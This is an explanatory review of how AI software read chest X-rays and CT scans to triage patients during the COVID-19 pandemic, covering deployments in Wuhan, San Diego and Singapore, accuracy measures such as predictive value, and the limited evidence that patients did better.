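# AI Triage of Chest Images in the COVID-19 Pandemic: How It Was Used and Whether Patients Did Better

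## How chest images were used to sort patients, and how software reads them

Triage means sorting patients, or their scans, by how urgently they need attention. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals in several countries used artificial intelligence (AI) software to help with this. The software analyzed chest X-rays and computed tomography (CT) scans, which use X-rays to show the lungs in cross-section, and produced a score, a flag, a heat map or a measurement of the diseased lung. Staff used the results to pick out likely COVID-19 cases, decide which image a radiologist should read next, support doctors in emergency departments, and judge how badly the disease had damaged the lungs.

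Most studies of these tools measured accuracy. Whether patients did better is harder to study, because outcomes also depend on how staff used the output and what treatment they could offer.

### Slow tests and full wards

The standard test for infection is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test, which looks for the virus's genetic material in a swab from the nose or throat. In early 2020, laboratories lacked swabs, supplies and machines. Results took from 6 to more than 48 hours, and at least 12 hours at most sites, according to *The Role of Chest Imaging in Patient Management during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which Rubin, Ryerson and colleagues (2020) wrote for the Fleischner Society, an international society of chest-imaging specialists. The wait averaged two and a half days across the 376 tests in *A Characteristic Chest Radiographic Pattern in the Setting of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021).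 A negative result also did not rule out infection. In early reports from Wuhan cited by Rubin and colleagues, the test detected only 37% to 71% of infected patients.

Hospitals had to place patients before test results came back. A wrong choice either exposed a patient with ordinary heart failure to the virus on a COVID-19 ward or exposed everyone on an ordinary ward to an infected patient. In the worst-hit cities, beds, ventilators, protective equipment and healthy staff were short, and Rubin and colleagues judged the usual wait for a test impractically long for deciding who should get them. A radiographer can take a chest X-ray in minutes, at the bedside if necessary, so doctors turned to imaging for a provisional answer.

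*The role of artificial intelligence in plain chest radiographs interpretation* (AlNuaimi and AlKetbi, 2022) describes a sudden rise in workload and a shortage of experienced chest radiologists. It also reports that for about 20% of chest X-rays, a general radiologist reported the image as normal and a second reader then found it abnormal. Qualified readers also differed a good deal among themselves. In *Chest X-Ray Findings in 636 Ambulatory Patients with COVID-19* (Weinstock, Echenique and colleagues, 2020), 11 board-certified radiologists each read a batch of X-rays from infected patients. One called 14% of the batch normal and another called 86% normal. The batches held different patients, which explains some of the gap, but surely not all of it. Software was appealing because it gave an answer in seconds and always gave the same answer for the same image.

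### What an X-ray or a CT scan can show

Chest images show the virus's effects on the lungs, not the virus itself. Inflammation of the air sacs first appears as ground-glass opacity, a hazy patch through which the lung's blood vessels remain visible. Consolidation is a denser patch that hides the vessels because fluid and cells have filled the air spaces. In *Chest CT Findings in Coronavirus Disease-19 (COVID-19)*, Bernheim, Mei and colleagues (2020) reviewed the scans of 121 infected patients from four centres in China and found both signs, typically in both lungs and towards their outer edges.

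CT shows faint, hazy "ground-glass" patches better than X-ray does. An X-ray flattens the chest into one picture, and *Diagnostic imaging in COVID-19 pneumonia* explains that a patch may be too thin to register or hidden behind the diaphragm. Another review, *A practical approach to imaging characteristics and standardized reporting of COVID-19*, puts X-ray's sensitivity for these patches at only 25% to 60%, even in studies of patients with clinically significant disease.

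The timing of a scan matters as much as the technique. In the Chinese series, 20 of the 36 patients scanned within two days of their first symptoms had a normal CT. CT showed disease in both lungs in 28% of that group, 76% of patients scanned on days three to five, and 88% of those scanned on days six to twelve.

The share of infected patients with abnormal X-rays also depends on where they seek care. Weinstock and colleagues studied 636 infected patients from walk-in urgent-care clinics around New York in March 2020 and found that 58.3% had normal X-rays. *Chest X-ray findings in a large cohort of 1117 patients* reports abnormal X-rays in about four out of five infected patients at presentation in four hospital centres in Lombardy. The Italian patients had a mean age of 63 and had come to hospital, while the New Yorkers were mostly younger and well enough to use a walk-in clinic. Even without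 software, X-rays can therefore pick up most infected people in one setting and fewer than half in another.

*How accurate is chest imaging for diagnosing COVID-19?* (2022), a Cochrane review, combined 94 studies of people with suspected infection. CT detected 86.9% of those who had COVID-19 and correctly cleared 78.3% of those who did not. X-ray detected 73.1% and correctly cleared 73.3%. In people without symptoms, CT detected only 55.7% of infections. These are averages, and results varied widely between studies (individual CT studies reported clearing anywhere from 10% to 99% of uninfected patients). Around half of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias. Software that reads the same images has the same limit, because there is little in the image to find if the infection has left no mark on the lungs.

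### What the professional bodies advised

The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2020) opposed using CT as a screening or first-line test for COVID-19. In its statement, updated on 22 March, it explained that a normal scan does not rule out infection and that an abnormal one may equally reflect influenza or another virus. It added that a scanner room may have to stand empty for about an hour after an infected patient is scanned, while the air clears. The ACR knew that some practices were already using CT to decide whom to test or admit, and it urged strong caution.

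Part of the enthusiasm for CT came from two early studies that reported sensitivity as high as 97%. *ACR Recommendations for the use of Chest Radiography and Computed Tomography* (2020), a notice on the US government's patient-safety site, AHRQ PSNet, cited a range of 67% to 93% from better studies.

About two weeks after the ACR's guidance, the Fleischner Society's panel gave more permissive advice for hospitals in crisis. Rubin and colleagues advised against imaging patients with mild symptoms unless they were at risk of getting worse, and saw no role for imaging in any mild case where resources were badly short. For sicker patients in an overwhelmed hospital without rapid tests, they recommended imaging for triage. Doctors there could presume COVID-19 from a strongly suggestive image, even if a test was negative. The panel acknowledged that this contradicted other published advice, and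 based it on the experience of members who had worked under those conditions. Wuhan's hospitals had relied on CT for much the same reasons.

The World Health Organization (WHO) followed in June with *Use of chest imaging in COVID-19* (2020). It suggested not using imaging for diagnosis when PCR results came back promptly. It suggested using imaging, alongside clinical and laboratory findings, when the test was unavailable or delayed, or when it was negative but doctors still strongly suspected COVID-19. It also suggested imaging to help decide between home and hospital, and between an ordinary ward and intensive care. WHO made all these recommendations conditional because the evidence for them was of low or very low certainty or consisted of expert opinion.

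The recommendations differ partly because they were written for different settings. The ACR was writing for a country where influenza was still far more common than COVID-19, while the Fleischner panel was writing partly for cities where the wards were full. The ACR wanted a viral test to confirm the diagnosis whatever the scan showed, and accepted only that local shortages might influence a practice's decision to use CT. The Fleischner panel and WHO also supported using imaging for diagnosis when test results were missing or late. By their reasoning, the case for diagnostic software was strongest in the weeks when tests were slowest and weakened once rapid tests arrived.

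### Infection, pneumonia or severity

Developers of COVID-19 imaging software had to decide whether it should detect infection, detect pneumonia or assess severity. These targets are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes the accuracy figures meaningless.

Software that targets infection is meant to predict the PCR result from the image. It must distinguish COVID-19 from other lung disease and also identify infected people whose lungs look clear. Software that targets pneumonia is meant to detect visible disease whatever its cause, so it also flags bacterial pneumonia. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, radiologists found opacities consistent with pneumonia in 401 of 569 patients with confirmed COVID-19 (70.5%). A perfect pneumonia detector would not have flagged the other 168, because their images showed no such opacities.

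A tool's sensitivity can be much lower for infection than for pneumonia. Sim, Ting and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model*, ran an X-ray tool at Singapore's national screening centre, where most of the patients were young men with few or no symptoms. The tool flagged 48 of 607 patients with a positive PCR test, a sensitivity of 8%, which is far too low for an infection test. But the team had built the tool to find pneumonia as judged by senior radiologists, and it found 78.8% of those cases.

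Some programs measure severity by outlining the opacities and calculating what share of the lung they occupy. Others score the patient's risk of needing intensive care or dying, and developers train these on the outcomes of earlier patients.

Hospitals could then put the output to different uses:

- **Reordering a queue.** The software moves flagged scans to the top of the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist still reads every scan, and only the order changes.
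- **Advising the doctor.** The output appears beside the image while a doctor, often an emergency doctor with no specialist training in radiology, decides what the image shows.
- **Grading the patient.** A severity score feeds into the choice between home, a ward and intensive care.

The harm from an error depends on how the software is used. When it sorts a queue of scans, a false alarm moves other patients' scans down one place. In the emergency department, a tired doctor who sees a false alarm may put an uninfected person on a COVID-19 ward. A severity score that is too low may contribute to a decision to send home someone who is about to deteriorate.

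### From labelled images to a flag

Most AI tools in radiology learn by supervised learning, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) describes as presenting the system with pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Here the input is an image and the desired output is its label. Modern systems learn from these pairs without being given a description of findings such as ground-glass opacity. In older computer-aided detection programs, engineers specified by hand the shapes and textures to look for.

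A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. For the Singapore tool, Sim and colleagues shrank every image to 224 by 224 points. A neural network, which is a long series of simple calculations with adjustable settings called weights, turns this grid into a number between 0 and 1. During training, the program compares that number with the image's label, which is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none. It then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. After many passes through thousands of images, the network usually gives pneumonia images higher scores than the rest.

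Thousands of images is a small number for training such software, but few hospitals had more in a new epidemic. The Singapore team therefore started with a network already trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays, and trained it further using 4,277 images from their own hospitals, 971 of them labelled as pneumonia. They held back a fifth of these images to check the network's progress on images it had not trained on. The finished tool combined seven such networks.

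If the radiologists missed faint disease when they labeled the images, a network trained this way will learn to classify it as normal. The network may also come to rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the lungs, such as a text marker in the corner of the film.

The software flags an image when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms. Human readers face the same trade-off. In *A Characteristic Chest Radiographic Pattern*, the strictest reading counted an X-ray as positive only if it had the typical COVID-19 appearance. That rule wrongly flagged just 6 of 176 uninfected patients, but it detected only 31 of 200 infected ones. The right threshold depends on the circumstances. Because hospital resources were short, the Singapore team chose a threshold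 meant to avoid over-diagnosis.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. Both change when the threshold moves, so researchers often also report the AUC (area under the curve), which sums up performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing two programs, but a doctor cannot use it to judge how far to trust a particular flag.

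For that, the doctor needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. For example, a hospital might use a hypothetical tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on two groups of 1,000 patients, one in which 20% are ill and another in which 5% are.

| | 20% ill | 5% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 50 |
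| Ill and flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Well patients | 800 | 950 |
| Well but flagged | 80 | 95 |
| All flagged patients | 240 | 135 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 30% |

The tool is the same in both columns, but two in three of its flags are right at the height of a wave and only three in ten are right in a quiet month. A hospital might have had good reason to trust the software in April and still be badly misled by it in July.

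When a condition is rare, the positive predictive value depends mostly on specificity. In the Singapore deployment, 189 of 3,714 X-rays (about 5%) showed pneumonia, and the sensitivity was close to that of the invented tool. But the specificity was higher, at 97.1%, and the positive predictive value was 59.1%, about double the 30% in the table.

### From an accurate output to a better outcome

Suppose software correctly flags the X-ray of a patient with early pneumonia who comes to an emergency department at night. The patient benefits only if the flag helps a doctor see disease they would have missed or seen later, and if this changes a decision, such as admitting the patient instead of discharging them. That decision must then lead to earlier or better treatment, and the treatment must work.

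Any of these steps can fail even when the software works as its makers promised. If the doctor had already spotted the pneumonia, the flag adds nothing. If the patient was short of breath and would have been admitted whatever the X-ray showed, a better reading doesn't change the decision. Reordering a queue can help only by saving time, so it does little when the queue is short. A better reading was especially unlikely to lead to better treatment in the spring of 2020, because when Rubin and colleagues wrote that April, no therapy had yet been shown to change the course of the disease. Oxygen, closer monitoring and a ventilator could still keep a patient alive, and prompt isolation could protect other people, though a study of the patient's own recovery would not measure that protection.

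There was little evidence on how chest imaging affected patients' health, even without software. WHO searched for studies of these effects when doctors used imaging to choose between hospital and home, and found none that met its criteria. It asked researchers to run randomised controlled trials, which would assign patients by chance to imaging or no imaging, and listed AI in chest imaging among the subjects that needed study.

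An AI tool can also make a reading worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead a doctor to act on a false alarm, for example by diagnosing pneumonia in a clear lung because the software marked it, or to overlook a visible opacity because the software didn't flag it. Testing the software alone can't reveal either mistake, because both depend on what the doctor would have concluded without it. Brady and colleagues warn that the bias may grow stronger when a radiologist is tired or when there are too few radiologists to supervise the output. Many hospitals had both problems in the spring of 2020.

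## CT software in Wuhan's fever clinics, early 2020

In January and February 2020, people in Wuhan with a fever or a cough went to fever clinics, the separate outpatient departments where Chinese hospitals see patients who may be infectious. China's guidelines required a laboratory test to confirm COVID-19, and hospital admission largely depended on that confirmation. The laboratories could not keep up. *Experiences and Practices in the Current Prevention and Control* reports that patients still waited a long time for results even when Hubei, the province around Wuhan, had about 100 laboratories running some 10,000 tests a day. CT was quicker, and hospitals came to rely on it.

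### How a scan came to count as a diagnosis

*Developments, Evolution, and Implications of National Diagnostic Criteria for COVID-19 in China* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares the seven editions of the national guidelines that China issued between 16 January and 3 March. All seven listed typical changes on a chest image among the signs of a suspected case, but outside Hubei only a laboratory result could confirm a suspected case. The fifth edition made an exception for Hubei because testing there was too slow. If a suspected patient's scan showed pneumonia, doctors there could record a "clinically diagnosed" case and start treatment without a PCR result.

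Shi, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The comparison of epidemiological characteristics between confirmed and clinically diagnosed cases*, date the revised rule to 8 February, while *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* says Hubei applied it from 12 February. On 13 February WHO (2020) noted that Hubei had reported 14,840 new cases overnight, nine in ten of them clinically diagnosed under the revised rule. WHO left the clinically diagnosed cases out of its own count and asked China when those patients had fallen ill. The sixth edition dropped the category on 19 February, once testing had improved.

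Doctors at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan soon published figures that seemed to support the use of CT. They had compared scans and PCR tests in 1,014 patients. *CT Provides Best Diagnosis for COVID-19* (2020), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that CT was positive in 97% of the 601 patients with a positive PCR test. It was also positive in 308 of the 413 with a negative one, so if the PCR results were right, CT was negative in only a quarter of the uninfected patients. The Tongji doctors thought the swabs had missed many infections, and they reclassified about 81% of the 308 as highly likely or probable cases. They may well have been right about the swabs, but they based the reclassification partly on the scans, so it is poor evidence that the scans were correct.

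Dou, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested the rule more directly in a small Shenzhen study, *Chest CT Images for COVID-19*. They compared 52 patients who had confirmed COVID-19 with 80 who had another viral pneumonia, such as influenza, and at least two negative tests for the new virus. Two radiologists who did not know the diagnoses looked for eight features on the scans, and none was significantly more common in either group. Ground-glass opacity, for example, appeared in 73% of the COVID-19 patients and 71% of the others. Commercial software from the Shanghai company United Imaging measured the diseased volume in each part of the lung, which did not differ significantly either. The study had only a 70% chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points, so it could have missed a modest difference. The software only measured opacities, and Dou and colleagues accept that a program trained to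 distinguish COVID-19 from other viral pneumonias might have done better.

In Wuhan in February 2020, most people with viral pneumonia probably had COVID-19, so a doctor who diagnosed it from every scan showing viral pneumonia would have been right more often than not. In a city with few COVID-19 cases and an ordinary influenza season, the same practice would have put many patients without the disease in isolation wards. It therefore made sense for China to confine the rule to Hubei.

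### Software within weeks

Shan Fei, a Shanghai radiologist, told the news site Sixth Tone that each patient's CT might contain 300 to 400 images and take up to 10 minutes to read (*Scan-Reading AI Systems Are Helping Doctors Diagnose COVID-19*). Hubei's cities had fewer than 4,500 radiologists. On 4 February, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called on AI companies to supply products for the epidemic, though several had already started.

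YITU, a Shanghai company that was already working on software for lung cancer, built its COVID-19 tool in four days with doctors from the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center. The centre began using it on 28 January, and four Hubei hospitals were using it by 5 February, according to the technology news site Synced. A YITU manager told Synced that the tool had a sensitivity of 97.3% and a specificity of 99% in 659 cases at the Shanghai centre. Synced did not report how many of the 659 were infected or what standard YITU used to decide this.

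Alibaba claimed that its software could diagnose COVID-19 specifically, with 96% accuracy. Gong Xiangyang, a radiologist in Zhejiang, told Sixth Tone that this sounded like "a PR gimmick", because COVID-19 can look identical to other pneumonias on CT. The Shenzhen results support his skepticism.

Infervision, a Beijing company whose software is normally used to find lung nodules that may be cancer, reported the widest deployment. In mid-January its staff noticed that hospitals in Hubei had begun using a pneumonia feature that customers had mostly ignored, and they retrained it on more than 2,000 images from COVID-19 patients. CAICT's *Example Applications of Digital Health Technology for Epidemic Prevention and Control* (2020) repeats the company's claim that the software was used at 34 hospitals and on more than 32,000 cases. It also cites Xu Haibo, head of radiology at Zhongnan Hospital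 in Wuhan, who said the software helped overworked staff identify the patients who most needed further examination and testing.

CAICT is a think tank under the same ministry that had asked for the products. Weinstein (2020), in *China's Use of AI in its COVID-19 Response*, describes CAICT's report as a compilation of news stories, company press releases and journal articles, and points out gaps in its evidence. According to CAICT, YITU's system came online in Shanghai on 21 February, more than three weeks after the date in the news reports, and served 93% of the city's confirmed patients. If they were already confirmed, the software was presumably measuring their disease rather than helping to detect it.

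Hospital and university teams published more detail. One group of more than 30 people, split between Beijing and Wuhan, had its first usable model seven days after receiving its first scans and was running it in 16 hospitals within four weeks. One network outlined the abnormal areas of lung, and another classified them by whether they looked like COVID-19. The group shipped the software on workstations that hospital staff could set up themselves and sent updates over the internet. The software processed a scan in 0.8 seconds on average. Doctors checked the outlined areas, whatever the result, and made the final decision. By early March the system was handling more than 1,300 scans a day.

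The group trained its final version on 1,136 cases, 723 of them COVID-19, and tested it on 282 others from the same five hospitals. Its sensitivity was 0.974 and its specificity 0.922, which means it missed about 4 of 154 infected patients and wrongly flagged about 10 of 128 others. Most of the infected patients came from Wuhan, while half of the comparison patients came from Beijing. The system could therefore have separated the two groups partly by differences between the hospitals' scanners, and a test on the same hospitals would not have exposed this. The first version, trained on 226 cases, was also less accurate (an AUC of 0.931, against 0.991 for the last), so hospitals that installed the system early did not get the accuracy the group finally reported.

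*Deep learning-based model for detecting 2019 novel coronavirus pneumonia* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measured whether software saved a radiologist time at Renmin Hospital of Wuhan University. The team included staff of a Wuhan medical technology company. On 5 February they enrolled 27 consecutive patients, and a radiologist with 30 years' experience diagnosed viral pneumonia in 16. The software flagged all 16, with two false alarms among the other 11, one caused by a scar and the other by gas in the stomach. Only 8 of the 16 had a confirmed infection, because the rest were outpatients whose test results the team could not easily follow.

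Ten days later, the same radiologist read the same 27 scans with the software's results on screen. His average reading time fell by 65%, from 116 seconds to about 41, and his diagnoses did not change. He may have been faster partly because he had seen the scans before. The experiment can't separate that effect from the software's, because it had only one reader, who always worked without the software first.

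### The test in three fever clinics

The strongest accuracy study from this period is *Deep learning-based triage and analysis of lesion burden for COVID-19* (2020), in which Wang, Xia and colleagues trained a U-Net on scans from 2,447 patients admitted to Tongji Hospital between 1 February and 3 March. Of these patients, 1,647 had COVID-19 confirmed by PCR and 800 did not have the disease. A U-Net is a type of network that classifies every point of an image, which allowed the software to outline opacities in the lungs. The software also raised an alert when a scan showed signs of COVID-19.

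Wang and colleagues then ran the software on scans from 2,120 consecutive cases at three fever clinics that had supplied no training data. The clinics were in Wuhan, where COVID-19 was common; Xianning, where it was less common; and Changsha, where it was rare. Because the cases were consecutive, they included difficult scans that a researcher might otherwise have left out, which may be why the software's specificity was lower than the figures other developers reported from easier or less well described tests.

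| Software | Test cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judged against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongji U-Net | 2,120 consecutive cases at three outside fever clinics | 92.3% | 85.1% | Radiologists' reports |
| Beijing–Wuhan system | 282 cases from the five hospitals that supplied its training data | 97.4% | 92.2% | PCR for the positive cases |
| Renmin model | 50 COVID-19 patients and 50 normal controls at one outside hospital | 98% | 94% | Known patient group |
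| YITU (company figures) | 659 cases at one Shanghai centre | 97.3% | 99% | Not stated |

The U-Net's AUC was 0.953 and its positive predictive value was 79.0%. These figures imply that about 38% of the 2,120 cases, or roughly 800, were positive. The software would have caught about 740 of them, missed about 60, and raised about 200 false alarms. If only 5% of scans were positive, the predictive value would drop to about 25%, so a doctor in Changsha could have learned little from the pooled figure about how far to trust an alert.

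"Positive" here means that a radiologist's report described signs of COVID-19. In *CT scan AI-aided triage for patients with COVID-19 in China*, a commentary published alongside the study, Vardhanabhuti (2020) explains that the test showed the software could find what human readers had found. When Wang and colleagues used PCR as the standard instead, sensitivity and specificity fell. Vardhanabhuti, a radiologist at the University of Hong Kong, still praised the study's size, range of scanners and choice of regions. He also liked that the team had tried the software on scans from before the outbreak to see how it handled other respiratory diseases.

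His other criticisms concern CT itself. Because early scans are often normal, an alert system would miss many patients at their first visit. Patients and staff can also infect one another around a shared scanner. Few countries could build fever clinics with their own CT scanners as quickly as China did.

### What a faster alert was worth

The software took a median of 0.55 minutes to flag a positive case. Radiologists took a median of 16.21 minutes to draft a report and 23.06 minutes to release it. Wang and colleagues concluded that building the software into routine work could help identify suspicious scans faster.

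The software could lead to earlier isolation and treatment, but its main evaluation was retrospective. The test patients were scanned between 22 January and 14 February, and the training data included patients admitted as late as 3 March. The finished software can't have existed when the test patients came to the clinics, so none of them was isolated or treated sooner because of it. The time to an alert is also not equivalent to the time to a radiologist's report, because the report gives a considered judgement on the whole scan and the alert only flags the scan for someone to look at. If the hospital still wants a radiologist's opinion before acting, an alert saves time only by moving the scan up the reading list.

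A typical patient in these clinics might therefore have gained about 22 minutes at best. Shi and colleagues found that the median time from first symptoms to diagnosis in Wuhan was 9 days for laboratory-confirmed cases and 11 days for clinically diagnosed ones. Twenty-two minutes is less than 0.2% of the shorter median, though some of that time passed before patients sought care.

The next step after an alert depended on the date. Before Hubei adopted the CT rule, and again after the sixth edition dropped it, staff swabbed patients with suspicious scans and, if they had the space, could isolate them until the result came back. While the rule was in force, a scan could be enough for a diagnosis, so a quick reading was most useful then, though the patient still needed a bed.

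Wuhan's designated hospitals were seriously short of beds in mid-February. The city opened 16 temporary "Fangcang" shelter hospitals in places such as stadiums and exhibition halls, which took in about 12,000 patients with mild or moderate disease, according to *Management of COVID-19 patients in Fangcang shelter hospital*. The simulations in *Fangcang shelter hospitals during the COVID-19 epidemic, Wuhan, China* suggest that opening them on 30 January instead of 5 February would have cut infections by 66% and deaths by 84%, though figures that large depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In another model, from *Quantitative assessment of the effectiveness of joint measures*, confirmed cases were about 7% higher if people waited four days after falling ill to visit a hospital than if they waited one. Delays between the visit and the diagnosis had a larger effect.

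Both models measure time in days. Accepting a scan in place of a PCR result could save days, and the health authorities allowed this by changing the rule, whether or not software read the scan. Having a computer read the scan first saved minutes. Accounts of AI in Wuhan tend to conflate these savings and give the software credit that belongs mostly to CT and the change in the guidelines.

Small time savings can still matter when radiologists are the bottleneck. If the saving at Renmin held for other readers, 75 seconds on each of 200 scans would free more than four hours of a radiologist's day. The Renmin team described waits of several hours for a CT report in Hubei that month, far longer than the 23 minutes in the fever-clinic study, so flagging could have saved a patient in such a hospital much more time. In an argument that CAICT reprinted, Infervision's founder, Chen Kuan, said that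 people who probably had the virus were waiting around hospitals for their results and could infect patients and staff. Shorter waits could plausibly have prevented some of those infections, but none of the studies or company reports counted infections in waiting rooms. The software also could not shorten the line for the scanner itself, where thousands of patients were waiting.

### The case for acting first

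Hospitals in Wuhan had to sort patients that week and could not wait for a trial. An infected person sent home could infect a whole household. *Disease burden and clinical severity of the first pandemic wave of COVID-19* defends the CT rule on the grounds that it let Hubei isolate and treat many people without delay while tests were short. Vardhanabhuti likewise judged that sorting patients by CT had worked in China when test results were slow or unavailable.

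Shi and colleagues went further and called clinical diagnosis "necessary and effective". They compared 21,960 clinically diagnosed cases with 29,886 confirmed ones and found a similar mix of ages and occupations, which they took as a sign that the rule had identified most patients correctly. This is weak evidence, because patients with another pneumonia might have shown the same mix. The clinically diagnosed patients were also much less likely to die (1.2% against 5.2%), which Shi and colleagues attribute to the sickest patients getting the scarce tests first. That probably accounts for much of the gap, but any uninfected people among the clinically diagnosed would also have lowered the death rate.

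The rule's main harm was to those people. Dou and colleagues warned that hospitals were putting patients with other infections alongside COVID-19 patients and delaying treatment for curable illnesses. They wanted anyone isolated without laboratory confirmation to have another PCR test or an antibody test. Isolating a healthy person in a single room for a few days does limited harm, but in a shared ward full of infected patients that person could catch the disease.

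The case for the software is narrower and in some ways easier to make, because a doctor checked every result in the Beijing–Wuhan system. A false alarm took a little of the doctor's attention, and a miss left the doctor roughly where they would have been without the software. This holds only as long as the doctor really checks, and Gong told Sixth Tone that some of his younger colleagues were already relying on the machines too much.

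The emergency was a good reason to install software before anyone had tested it properly, but a weaker reason for learning so little once it was running. A hospital could have switched the alerts on and off on alternate days and recorded how long flagged patients waited for a report, a swab and a bed. No patient would have had worse care than the hospital was giving before the software arrived. The Shanghai centre was comparing YITU's system with United Imaging's to see which worked better, but this would not show whether patients did better with either system than with neither. When Wang and colleagues' results appeared in October 2020, Hubei's CT rule had ended nearly eight months earlier, and Vardhanabhuti was still asking for studies of clinical outcomes.

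## Chest X-ray software in San Diego and Singapore, 2020

The Wuhan studies mostly measured accuracy and reading time. During the same first wave, researchers in San Diego asked emergency doctors whether an AI tool had contributed to their decisions, and researchers in Singapore timed radiologists' reports before and after an AI tool began reordering their reading list. Both tools looked for pneumonia of any cause on chest X-rays.

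### A heat map beside the X-ray

Albert Hsiao and his colleagues at the University of California San Diego had been working on their pneumonia software for 18 months when COVID-19 reached the United States, according to KFF Health News. On 25 March 2020, 12 days after the president declared a national emergency, the university's health system turned on the software in its emergency departments (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020, *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*).

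The hospital's computers sent each frontal X-ray to Amazon's cloud service, where a neural network estimated the probability of consolidation at every point of the image. A colour-coded heat map of those probabilities appeared alongside the original X-ray about four minutes later, on average, and doctors could open the map on any workstation in the department. The team chose a map over a single number because it wanted doctors to judge the output together with everything else they knew about the patient. Each map was labelled "for investigational use only".

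The team trained the network on 25,684 X-rays from a public collection of the US National Institutes of Health. All predated the pandemic, and no public set of labelled COVID-19 X-rays existed when the team built the software. The network's AUC was 0.854. Carlile and colleagues report a sensitivity of 82.8%, a specificity of 72.6% and an accuracy of 81.6%. These figures are consistent only if about 88% of the test images showed pneumonia. That would be a strange test set, so the sensitivity and specificity may have been swapped. Either way, the tool would raise many false alarms. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with pneumonia, the printed figures would mean about 83 correct flags and 247 wrong ones.

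An emergency doctor usually looks at an X-ray before a radiologist has reported it. The wait for the report can be long at night, when only 27% of US academic hospitals have a senior radiologist on site to give the final reading, according to a figure cited by Carlile and colleagues. If the heat map helped anyone, it was probably doctors working at night, who would otherwise have acted on their own reading alone.

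### What the doctors reported

From 8 April to 9 May, the two departments took 1,960 chest X-rays and the software analysed 1,855 of them. Research assistants, working remotely to avoid infection, contacted doctors during an eight-hour shift each day and asked them up to three questions about a particular X-ray. They collected 202 responses.

The doctors said the map was easy to use in 178 of the 202 responses, and that it had contributed to their decision in 41 (20%). Residents, who are still training in their specialty, said it had contributed in 18 of 70 responses (26%), and attending physicians, who are fully qualified, in 23 of 132 (17%). This difference could easily be due to chance in a sample this small, although it would make sense for less experienced readers to rely on the software more.

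In those 41 responses, the doctors also said how the map had contributed. Twelve responses concerned the treatment plan, 11 concerned tests, and 11 concerned how long the patient stayed in the department. Only four, or 2% of all responses, concerned the choice between admission and discharge, which is the decision most people think of as triage.

A doctor could also answer "yes" without having changed anything, because the question was whether the map had contributed, and a map that confirmed what the doctor already thought might well count. The answers about tests did not distinguish more tests from fewer, and the answers about time did not distinguish longer stays from shorter ones. A doctor who ordered a needless CT scan because of the software would have given the same answer as one who caught a pneumonia because of it.

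Carlile and colleagues did not compare the doctors' decisions with patients' final diagnoses, so the study can't show whether those decisions improved. They also had no control group of patients whose doctors saw only the plain X-ray. They used a convenience sample of doctors who were on shift and willing to answer, and they acknowledge that keen early adopters or determined critics may have been over-represented. The 202 responses came from 45 doctors, so a few enthusiasts could have supplied much of the 20%. Hsiao and Brian Hurt, who co-wrote the paper, had developed the software.

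The hospital's individual cases are more persuasive in one respect, because they show what changed. UC San Diego Health (2020) reported on a patient with no symptoms of COVID-19 who had a chest X-ray for another reason. The software marked signs of early pneumonia, which a radiologist later confirmed. Becker's Hospital Review's *How UC San Diego Health, AWS implemented an AI imaging algorithm* describes a man who came in with diarrhoea and a fever. His doctors did not suspect COVID-19 and first read his X-ray as "fine", but the software flagged it and he then tested positive. Carlile and colleagues report that several doctors ordered PCR tests because of the map and that some of these tests led to patients being quarantined.

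There is no reason to doubt these accounts, and an early quarantine may have protected other patients and staff. But hospitals tend to remember their successes. Nobody can say whether the software helped the doctors overall without knowing how often it coloured in healthy lungs, and how many tests and isolation beds were used as a result. It is also unclear how much time the software saved in the first case, since a radiologist would have read the X-ray anyway.

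Hsiao later said in ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Could Help Triage COVID-19 Patients in the Emergency Department* that emergency doctors had found the software useful "in a quarter of their patients". The published figure was a fifth of survey responses, rather than patients. Carlile and colleagues more cautiously called their results hypothesis-generating and planned a randomised controlled trial with human comparison groups as an expansion of the work.

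### What the US regulator allowed

Carlile and colleagues did not need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, because the university's ethics board had approved their study and the software was labelled as investigational. Companies that wanted to sell COVID-19 imaging software faced stricter rules, which the FDA relaxed on 23 April, about a month after San Diego's tool went live.

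Normally, a company that makes a significant change to a device on the market must first file a 510(k), a notice showing that the new version is about as safe and effective as an existing device. Mezher (2020), in *FDA eases rules for imaging systems, fetal and maternal monitoring devices*, reports that the FDA now let companies skip this step for certain changes that created no undue risk. According to the text reprinted by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), the agency did "not intend to object to limited modifications" of image-analysis software for urgent COVID-19 needs.

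AuntMinnie's *FDA relaxes rules on imaging modifications for COVID-19* reports that the FDA would let companies add functions that outlined and measured the lungs, or that helped doctors find signs such as ground-glass opacity, which COVID-19 shares with other diseases. Companies could also add measurements for following a patient's progress. The FDA saw undue risk in software that claimed to predict a patient's outcome or to tell COVID-19 from other lung diseases. It also saw undue risk in software meant to be the sole or main basis for diagnosing COVID-19 or for triaging people who might have it.

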